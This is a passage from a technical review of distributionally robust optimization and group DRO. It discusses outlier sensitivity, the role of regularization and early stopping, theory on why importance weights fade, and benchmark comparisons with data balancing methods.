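The instability is harder to dismiss. Over a training run on CelebA, worst-group accuracy with CVaR had a standard deviation of more than 21 points. The standard deviation of average accuracy was 11.5 points, compared with 0.7 for ERM. The result therefore depends heavily on stopping at the right epoch, and Zhai and colleagues needed group labels to find it. They tried several selection rules that don't use group labels, such as choosing the checkpoint with the lowest CVaR loss, and found none satisfactory.

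They traced the problem to outliers, which are examples from outside the distribution of interest, such as those with wrong labels. On COMPAS, they trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times, discarding 1,000 examples in all. DRO was accurate and stable when trained on the remaining 4,049. When they then randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM became only slightly worse, but both DRO methods became much worse and unstable again.

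The label reversal is good evidence that DRO is sensitive to errors. The removal experiment is less clear. No model in the study predicted reoffending with much more than 69% accuracy, so many of the 1,000 "outliers" were probably accurate records of people who did not behave as their data suggested. The instability may also have arisen because DRO pushed predictions close to 50%, as it seemed to do in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. Tiny changes to the model would then reverse many decisions, which could explain why accuracy jumped up and down while the robust loss fell steadily.

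### Why wrong labels get so much weight, and what DORO does

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples, or 5%, have wrong labels. A model that has learned the correct pattern will confidently predict a different label for these examples, so they will have the highest losses. With α = 10%, CVaR trains on the 100 examples with the highest losses, so half the training weight is on wrong labels, compared with 5% under ERM. Choosing a smaller α to protect smaller groups makes this worse, and at α = 5% all the weight is on wrong labels. Chi-squared DRO has an additional problem, because it gives more weight to an example the further its loss is above the threshold.

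DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) discards the highest losses before taking the worst case. For each batch, the algorithm

1. computes the loss of every example and sorts them,
2. drops the fraction ε with the highest losses,
3. calculates the CVaR or chi-squared objective on the rest, and
4. updates the model to reduce that objective.

With ε = 5% in the example, DORO drops the 50 wrong labels and trains on the worst 95 of the other 950 examples, all correctly labeled. If the user underestimates the share of wrong labels and sets ε = 2%, 30 of them remain among the worst 98 examples and receive 31% of the weight. The algorithm makes a new selection at every step, so a dropped example can return later.

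DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than the matching DRO method in all six comparisons in the table. The confidence intervals overlap in three of them, but not for either method on COMPAS or for CVaR on CelebA. DORO also had the advantage of an extra setting to tune, ε. Zhai and colleagues say that DORO improved average accuracy in every case too, but their figures show a fall from 83.9% to 82.2% for chi-squared DRO on CelebA. Training varied less with DORO than with DRO, but still more than with ERM.

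### Telling a rare group from a set of errors

DORO can only help if the examples it drops are errors and the ones it keeps include the rare groups. Hashimoto and colleagues had warned that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group, and they left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a method that can do both.

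That answer works only if errors have higher losses than rare groups, and they don't always. Suppose 1% of the comments in a dataset contain a slur and are labeled "non-toxic". They may be annotation mistakes, or they may come from members of a community who use the word among themselves without offense. If the text and labels are identical in both cases, any model has the same losses on them, so a method that uses only losses must treat them the same. Yet a developer would want to discard the mistakes and give the community's comments more weight. Telling the two apart requires further information, such as a second annotation or knowledge of the author.

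Duchi and Namkoong's averaging example has the same weakness. If a recording fault places one measurement in a thousand around 10, with the same noise as the others, the CVaR estimate approaches 5 instead of 0.5 as α shrinks, because the faulty readings count as a third group in the limit.

The smallest of the 16 groups in CelebA holds about 0.8% of the data. The stability tests used ε = 1%, so DORO could have dropped a group of that size entirely if it had the highest losses. The best values of α were between 0.1 and 0.3, far above the 0.008 needed to cover the smallest group. At α = 0.2, the CVaR bound covers only groups with at least a fifth of the data, so the improvement in CelebA's worst group did not come from a guarantee that applied to groups as small as 0.8%.

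Zhai and colleagues did prove a bound for data with outliers. If ε is at least the true share of outliers and the mean squared loss on clean data is at most σ², the loss of every group holding at least α of the clean data is no more than

$$\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

where CVaR with the subscript ε is the DORO objective. But by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no model that satisfies the assumption can have a group loss above σ/√α, however it was trained. The second term in the bound exceeds this value once ε is greater than about α/9. For groups of 10%, the theorem is therefore uninformative when ε is above roughly 1.1%, and for the smallest group in CelebA when it is above 0.09%.

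### Tests from 2025

Newer work confirms the sensitivity to outliers for a different robust objective. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, average over many plausible distributions and give extra weight to those with high loss, instead of using only the worst one. On three small real datasets (diabetes, wine quality and liver disorders), their method had lower and less variable error than both unregularized and L1-regularized models. The tests used held-out data from the same source, so they measure stability between samples, not performance after a shift.

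They then simulated a linear regression with many inputs and replaced 5% of the observations with draws from a very different distribution. The robust training loss fell and leveled off, but test error rose until the method was worse than ordinary least squares. Adding a filter like DORO's made the method better than least squares again, and 200 repetitions gave similar results. The outliers in this simulation did not come from the target distribution, so dropping them could not harm a minority group.

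Another approach is to learn the groups during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a mixture of experts, in which a gating network combines the predictions of several small networks, in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*. Each expert stands for a hidden group, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the average loss (95%) and the worst hidden group's loss (5%). The method needs no predefined groups, but the gating network uses sensitive attributes such as race or sex.

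They compared it with ordinary networks and with adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which gives more weight to poorly predicted examples without using group labels. The table shows mean squared error in the worst group, averaged over 10 runs. Lower is better.

| Model | Law school | Crime | Census survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no sensitive attributes | 0.830 | 0.0326 | 0.0053 |
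| ARL, no sensitive attributes | 0.829 | 0.0300 | 0.0053 |
| Ordinary network, all attributes | 0.818 | 0.0285 | 0.0046 |
| Ordinary mixture, all attributes | 0.823 | 0.0286 | 0.0048 |
| Mixture with DRO term, gating on sensitive attributes | 0.814 | 0.0287 | 0.0047 |
| Mixture with DRO term, gating on all attributes | 0.813 | 0.0271 | 0.0049 |

ARL reduced the worst-group error by 8% on the crime data and made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The mixtures with a DRO term did better than ARL, but most of that advantage probably comes from the sensitive attributes, since an ordinary network given the same attributes also beat ARL on all three datasets. Compared with that network, the better DRO mixture had 0.7% less worst-group error on the law school data, 5% less on crime, and slightly more on the census survey. When Liu and colleagues varied the weight of the DRO term, increasing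 it generally lowered the worst-group error, but raising it beyond modest values helped little.

A simpler version of the method, built from linear models, cut worst-group error by 11% in a simulation that matched its assumptions. On the real datasets, it sometimes failed to converge or produced nearly identical groups. Both 2025 studies used simulated or tabular data, so neither shows whether group-free DRO has become more stable on images and text.

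## Why does group DRO need strong regularization or early stopping?

Group DRO uses labels that identify which examples belong to a minority. But when a large neural network fits every training example, ERM already brings every group's training loss close to zero, leaving group DRO almost nothing to improve. To do better than ERM, group DRO needs regularization, meaning anything that stops the network from fitting the training data so closely. The two most important kinds here are an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete.

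### Experiments with and without regularization

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 by fine-tuning ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. In the standard setting, ResNet-50 had an L2 penalty of λ = 0.0001 and trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. BERT had no L2 penalty and trained for 20 epochs with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. They then raised the L2 penalty for ResNet-50 to λ = 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In a separate experiment, they kept the standard settings but stopped training after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

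The table gives accuracy in the worst group, in percent.

| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
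| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With the standard settings, both methods got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group. On CelebA and MultiNLI, they also had almost the same worst-group test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brought no improvement here, but that does not fit their result on Waterbirds, where group DRO was 16.9 points ahead. The standard deviation from sampling the test images is only about 2 points there, so the choice of test images cannot explain the lead, though variation between training runs might.

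Regularization made a large difference. When a network cannot fit everything, the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. ERM left most of the errors in the rare groups, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3% with the strong penalty. Group DRO kept high accuracy on the rare groups in training, and most of it carried over to the test data. (After early stopping on the image datasets, group DRO was more accurate on the test data than in training. This probably means that the training figures are averages over an epoch in which the network was still improving.)

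The ERM model that stopped after one epoch is a weak baseline because it had barely begun to learn the rare groups. A fairer comparison is between early-stopped group DRO and the best ERM result in the table for each dataset. Group DRO is then ahead by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was up to 3 points lower than ERM's with the same early stopping.

Neither kind of regularization always works. For BERT, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalties between 0.01 and 10, and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or got worse. Only early stopping helped on MultiNLI.

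Group DRO still outperformed ERM when the groups were only roughly right. Another CelebA experiment with a strong penalty replaced the male/female label with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups instead of 4. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

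### A correction for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of group DRO fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 in the largest. A low training loss is therefore less reassuring in a small group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that depends on the number of training examples n_g in each group:

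$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here L̂_g is the average training loss of group g. They chose the constant C by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The square root follows the usual form of theoretical bounds on overfitting.

On Waterbirds, the best value was C = 2. This adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The landbirds count as the worse group only if their training loss is at least 0.23 higher, so training continues to concentrate on the waterbirds after the two losses are equal. With C = 4, the correction was too large and the large groups did worse.

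The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The penalty had already made overfitting on CelebA more equal across groups, and the smallest group has 1,387 examples, so the same C would add just 0.05 to its loss. The adjustment has no counterpart in ERM, because adding constants to an average loss doesn't change which model minimizes it.

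### Why the weights stop mattering

Group DRO affects the network only through the weights it gives to examples, so it shares a problem that researchers had already found with fixed weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 epochs without regularization.

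Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, most of the weightings had no visible effect. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of the test labels, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random seed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the random variation. The weights lost their effect even when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

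The shape of the loss explains this. Take the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, where m is again the margin. Cross-entropy has almost the same shape for large margins. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin. For a weight of 256, that is about 5.5. This is a large change when margins are around 5, but a small one when they are around 100. Once a network classifies every example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs, so the margins keep growing and the weights matter less and less.

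Earlier work had shown that if a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on an unweighted logistic loss moves its decision boundary toward the one that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples, called the maximum-margin classifier. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the copies lie in the same place, so they cannot move the maximum-margin boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the weights lose their effect.

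An L2 penalty keeps the parameters, and therefore the margins, from growing indefinitely. As expected, Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the importance weights' effect and dropout did not. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it, for reasons they could not fully explain. They objected that with an L2 penalty, the effect of an importance weight of 10 depends on the penalty's strength, λ, which has no obvious connection to the importance weights. Sagawa and colleagues did not solve this problem in 2019, but chose the penalty's strength by trial and error, using validation data with group labels.

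### Why fitting the rare examples is not enough

The network classifies every rare training example correctly, so the weights losing their effect does not explain why it does badly on the worst group at test time. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by changing the size of the model, using fixed weights that gave every group equal importance. On CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks of increasing width. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network.

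Larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error. The narrowest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing, while wide networks misclassified none of it in training and more than 60% in testing. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 features. Models that fitted all the training data had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%.

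They explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize. Only 240 of the 4,795 training birds in Waterbirds appear on the less common background for their class, so a network can reach zero training error by relying on the background and memorizing those 240. It could instead rely on the bird, but would then have to memorize every image in which the bird is too small or unclear to classify from its general appearance. If there are more than 240 such images, relying on the background requires less memorization. Training favors solutions with small parameters, and these tend to memorize less. Memorizing the rare training images doesn't help the network classify new ones, so it does badly on the worst group in testing.

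They tested this explanation on simulated data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The background-like feature was much less noisy than the true one. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When all groups were the same size, larger models had lower worst-group error.

They also proved that, for linear models, worst-group error can be at least two thirds in a large model but below one quarter in a small one. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, compared with 19 in Waterbirds, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it is in practice. If the memorization account is right, discarding majority examples should help large models even without regularization, and it did.

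### A proof for changing weights

Those results concern fixed weights, but group DRO changes its weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the results to changing weights. It defines generalized reweighting as any method that minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes ERM, fixed weights, CVaR and group DRO.

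Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. A gradient step with learning rate η and weights q_i is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,(\theta_t \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Each example moves the parameters along its own input x_i, and its weight affects only how far they move. The total change from the starting point is therefore a sum of multiples of the training inputs, which means it lies in their span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point reachable this way fits all the labels, so any method whose training loss goes to zero must end there.

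Take two training inputs, (1, 1, 0) with label +1 and (1, 0, 1) with label −1, and start from zero. Every reachable parameter vector has the form

$$a(1,1,0) + b(1,0,1) = (a+b,\; a,\; b)$$

Fitting the labels requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = −1, which gives (0, 1, −1). Other vectors fit the labels too, such as (1, 0, −2), but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them. Gradient descent therefore converges to (0, 1, −1) under every positive weighting of the two examples, provided the learning rate is small enough.

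The weights do change the path that training takes. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first step leads to (0.4, 0.45, −0.05). This model predicts 0.85 for the first example, which is nearly right, and 0.35 for the second, which has the wrong sign until the sixth step. With equal weights, both signs are right from the first step. But after 100 steps, each parameter of the unequally weighted model is within 0.001 of its value in (0, 1, −1), so long training nearly removes the effect of the weights, while early stopping preserves it.

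A penalty can preserve it too, if it is strong enough. Adding (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss in this example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, gives the following end points:

| Penalty μ | Final parameters | Prediction for +1 example | Prediction for −1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, −1) | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.001 | (0.003, 0.996, −0.993) | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 0.1 | (0.167, 0.750, −0.583) | 0.92 | −0.42 |

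The weights matter only when the regularization penalty is large enough to worsen the model's fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues observed this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO converged to the same linear model with no penalty or a small penalty, but to three different models when the small penalty was made 100 times larger.

The result also holds for very wide neural networks. As such a network gets wider, its parameters move less from their starting values during training, and it behaves more like a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients at the start. The argument about the span then applies to those gradients. For squared loss, the long-run difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network goes to zero as the width increases. With an L2 penalty, if the training loss falls below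 ε, the predictions of a very wide reweighted network differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most a constant times √ε.

Classification is different because the parameters grow without limit instead of converging. For a linear model with logistic loss, all the methods covered by the theorem approach the maximum-margin classifier. For wide networks, Zhai and colleagues could prove a result only with a penalty. If the penalty is too weak to prevent a low training loss, the network predicts the same class as a fixed maximum-margin model, except on inputs close to that model's decision boundary.

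Most of these results assume that each example's weight converges to a positive limit. This is plausible for group DRO, which stops adjusting the weights once all the losses are close to zero, and Zhai and colleagues confirmed it in the experiment with six digits. The limits have to be positive because, if the second example above has a weight of zero, training ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gets that example wrong. CVaR violates the assumption because it gives zero weight to all examples below its threshold, but the basic linear result still covers it whenever its training loss goes to zero.

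The theorems describe what happens after unlimited training, in linear models or in networks so wide that their internal features barely change. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions. The theorems therefore do not show that reweighting is useless, although the paper's title might suggest that they do. They also do not contradict the successes of 2019, which came from networks trained with early stopping or with a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

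### A loss that keeps the weights effective

The classification results also depend on the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls like 1/mᵅ for large margins, where α is a positive constant. A weight then has a different effect:

$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{\left(m / w^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

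With this loss, a weight divides the margin instead of subtracting from it. When α = 1, a weight of 256 divides any margin by 256, so its effect does not fade as margins grow. Wang and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained with this loss approaches a boundary that depends on the weights. In a simplified problem with a large and a small class, they showed that its error on balanced test data can approach zero, while the maximum-margin classifier keeps an error of at least one eighth. The weight that achieves this is roughly the cube of the ratio between the class sizes, rather than the ratio itself.

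They then trained ResNet-50 on 2% of CelebA until it fitted all 3,255 images, only 33 of which were in the smallest group. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with standard errors.

| Training | Cross-entropy | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 43.1 ± 2.9 | not reported |
| Fixed weights | 43.1 ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 66.5 ± 1.9 |

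As the theory predicts, fixed weights made no difference with cross-entropy but helped with the new loss. The new loss used more extreme weights, but squaring the weights in a separate experiment did not help cross-entropy. Fixed weights can therefore affect a network even when it fits all its training data.

But changing the loss was no better than stopping early. On test data with equal numbers from each group, early-stopped cross-entropy with ordinary weights was 84.9% accurate. The new loss reached 82.7% with squared weights when trained to a perfect fit, and 85.9% when it was also stopped early.

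The 17-point improvement in the worst group from group DRO with cross-entropy is harder to explain, because the network fitted all the training data. It resembles the unexplained lead on Waterbirds in 2019. Both runs may have ended before the effect of the weights faded, since they took about 5,000 and 11,000 parameter updates, compared with about 64,000 for the full CelebA dataset, where group DRO gained nothing. But the full CelebA run also used a lower learning rate, and fixed weights had already lost their effect in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. So group DRO can keep some of its benefit when the network fits the training data perfectly, but neither paper establishes when this happens.

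### Fine-tuning for a few epochs

Most developers today fine-tune a large pretrained model briefly. The theorems of Zhai and colleagues allow for a pretrained start, because the end point of training depends on the initial parameters as well as the training inputs. A better start can therefore improve the result, but it improves ERM and group DRO alike. The theorems also assume unlimited training, which fits current practice less well. BERT users normally fine-tune for three or four epochs, but when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle.

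The most direct evidence for group DRO itself comes from 2019 results on MultiNLI, where longer fine-tuning almost eliminated its advantage over ERM. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 11.7 points higher with group DRO than with ERM after 3 epochs of fine-tuning, but only 0.7 points higher after 20.

More recent experiments show the same pattern for simpler methods. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments and ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They balanced the classes by giving the rarer class more weight or drawing examples from it more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, where the classes are most unequal, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training and ended no better than without balancing. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent most of the damage. They attribute the collapse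 to overfitting on the rare group within the rare class, such as blond men. They did not test group DRO, and they deliberately trained longer than usual, with about three times the normal number of updates on CelebA.

Fine-tuning also tends to use a different optimizer. AdamW, which LaBonte and colleagues used, rescales the step for each parameter separately, so its updates may leave the span of the inputs. In the example with two inputs, a first step that moves every parameter by the same amount goes toward (1, 1, −1), which is outside the span. The proof of a common end point therefore does not apply. But the effect of the weights still faded when Byrd and Lipton repeated their cat and dog experiment with Adam, a closely related optimizer.

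Current practice follows the advice to stop early. For example, *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of dialect bias in safety filters, fine-tunes DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with group DRO for only three epochs. It sets weight decay (AdamW's version of an L2 penalty) to 0.01, a strength that did not help BERT in 2019, so any protection against overfitting probably comes from the short training.

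Starting group DRO too early may also cause problems. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as very sensitive to random initialization and to noisy minority examples in the first epochs, and therefore keeps the group weights equal during a warm-up period. With a long warm-up, though, the network may already fit the rare examples by the time the weights begin to adapt.

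The right stopping point depends on how closely the model fits the rare groups, and the number of epochs is a poor guide to that. When Delzer and Bender used group DRO to correct models that already relied on spurious correlations, it often needed several hundred epochs to stabilize, and sometimes more than a thousand, yet it still improved average accuracy across groups on most of their datasets. Developers can check the fit by comparing each group's training and validation loss. This check may be especially important for models with billions of parameters, which none of these experiments fine-tuned. A larger model may fit a small group in fewer passes, so even three epochs could be too many.

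## Does group DRO beat well-tuned ordinary training and simple data balancing?

With a strong penalty or early stopping, group DRO is far more accurate on the worst group than ERM with the same settings. But ERM may work best with different settings. The gain may also come from the group labels, which ERM doesn't use, rather than from the worst-case objective.

### The comparison of 2019

Sagawa and colleagues tested both possibilities with a larger search and a second baseline, upweighting. Upweighting draws training examples from every group with equal probability. They tried three L2 penalties for each method on the image datasets, and kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation from sampling the test examples.

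| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.4 |

Group DRO beat ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. On the two image datasets, however, upweighting achieved almost nine tenths of that gain. Group DRO beat upweighting by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, and the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs.

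Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds may not come from its worst-case objective, because only group DRO had the correction for group size in this comparison. Without the correction, its best score was 86.0%, below upweighting's 88.0%, although the 86.0% came from a narrower search. On CelebA, group DRO beat upweighting even without the correction.

### What more tuning did for ERM

In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much wider search and added four ways of balancing the data:

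- Class subsampling discards examples until every class is as small as the smallest one.
- Group subsampling does the same for groups.
- Class reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that each batch has, on average, equal numbers from every class.
- Group reweighting does this for groups, so it is the same method as the upweighting of 2019.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs.

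| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
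| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

After extra tuning, group DRO's gain over ERM fell from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7.2 on CelebA, mostly because ERM scored 22 points higher than in 2019 on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the tuning barely helped ERM, and group DRO's gain stayed at about 10 points.

A likely cause of the change is the range of settings each study tried. Sagawa and colleagues fixed the batch size at 128 and paired each of the three penalties with a single learning rate, the highest that gave stable training. Idrissi and colleagues sampled from 105 combinations of learning rate, penalty and batch size for the image datasets. Their best ERM model for Waterbirds used batches of four images and ran for 257 epochs, or about 309,000 parameter updates, compared with 11,400 in a full 300-epoch run with batches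 of 128. Model selection cannot explain the change, because both studies chose models by worst-group accuracy on group-labeled validation data. Without those labels, every method in the 2021 study lost at least 10 points on average.

Small batches make each update noisier, which may have acted as regularization. But the best ERM model for CelebA used a batch size of 128 and a penalty of 0.1, and the 2019 search included both. The main difference for CelebA seems to be a learning rate ten times as high. Neither study changed one setting at a time, so the exact cause is unknown.

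*Contextures* (2025) reports an argument that reweighting looked better than ERM in earlier work only because researchers had not tuned ERM enough. The 2021 results support this for Waterbirds and partly for CelebA, but not for CivilComments, where group reweighting still beat well-tuned ERM by 10.7 points.

On the image datasets, ERM's results also depended more on the choice of hyperparameters. Among its five best settings for Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, compared with 86.4% to 88.2% for group DRO's five best. The pattern on CelebA was similar, but on the text datasets the two methods were about equally sensitive. A team that can do only a few training runs on images will probably see a larger gain from group DRO than the difference in final scores.

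The 2021 study may also understate group DRO's performance. Idrissi and colleagues don't list the correction for group size among the settings they tuned, which may be why their group DRO scored 87.1% on Waterbirds instead of 91.4%. If we take each method's better score from the two studies, group DRO beats ERM by 5.9 points on Waterbirds and 9.2 on CelebA, and beats group subsampling by 2.3 and 3.3. This comparison is only a rough guide because different teams trained the models.

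### Balancing against group DRO

Group DRO beat group subsampling by an average of 1.7 points across all four datasets, but the whole lead came from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO and group reweighting both averaged 81.3%, and group subsampling averaged 82.2%. A significance test found no difference between these three methods on any dataset except MultiNLI. With only five runs each, the test could easily miss a difference of two or three points.

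MultiNLI also shows how much the search itself can change scores. Its three classes are almost the same size, so class subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 training examples, and class reweighting changes almost nothing. Both methods are therefore practically the same as ERM, yet subsampling scored 64.9%, reweighting 68.0% and ERM 67.6%. The standard deviations don't fully reflect this variation because they come from repeating one chosen setting, not the search. Leads of up to three points in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

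Group subsampling discards most of the data. It keeps 56 images from each of the four groups in Waterbirds, or 224 out of 4,795, and about 3% of CelebA, 4% of MultiNLI and 19% of CivilComments. This made each epoch about seven times as fast as with group DRO, but total computation also depends on the number of epochs. On CelebA, the best subsampled model had processed about 45,000 images when training stopped, compared with 2.5 million for group DRO. On Waterbirds, subsampling processed more images than group DRO, about 39,000 compared with 29,000, because it needed 175 epochs rather than 6.

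### Why subsampling needs less regularization

Idrissi and colleagues also tested the methods without early stopping and with only the weakest penalty. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12 for group reweighting and 9.4 for ERM, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. Under these conditions, group subsampling would therefore be about 7 points ahead of group DRO.

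With long training, a linear model approaches the maximum-margin boundary. Giving examples different positive weights cannot move that boundary, but subsampling can, because it removes examples, including some nearest to the boundary.

The effect of subsampling depends on which examples it removes. Class subsampling also removes data, yet it lost 8.5 points without regularization. On Waterbirds, it equalizes the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds but leaves about 95% of each class on its usual background, so a network can still use the background to classify the birds. After group subsampling, the background matches the bird's class only half the time, so relying on it no longer helps.

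Idrissi and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simulated problem containing one true feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. ERM relied on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorize the rare examples. Group subsampling and group reweighting both learned the true feature, but reweighting did well only when training stopped at the right time. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared ways of balancing groups and found that upsampling and upweighting made worst-group accuracy fall substantially during training on CelebA and CivilComments.

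Resampling and reweighting add no new settings, but reweighting still depends heavily on the penalty and the stopping point. This qualifies common advice such as that in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in the source of data, which describes both methods as fast and free of hyperparameters.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early-stopped reweighting works because it resembles subsampling. The network sees the rare examples many times before it has seen all the common ones. They estimate that their best reweighted model for CelebA saw only 44% of the majority images. But if an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has images, their formula gives 44% after about one epoch, and according to their list of best settings, this model trained for six. By then it would have seen about 97% of the majority images, so the resemblance is too weak to explain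 the CelebA result.

### Why discarding data can help

Standard learning theory predicts that discarding data increases error, because its usual bounds cover the worst classifier that fits all the training examples, and more classifiers fit a smaller dataset. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) instead studies the maximum-margin classifier, which training tends to approach.

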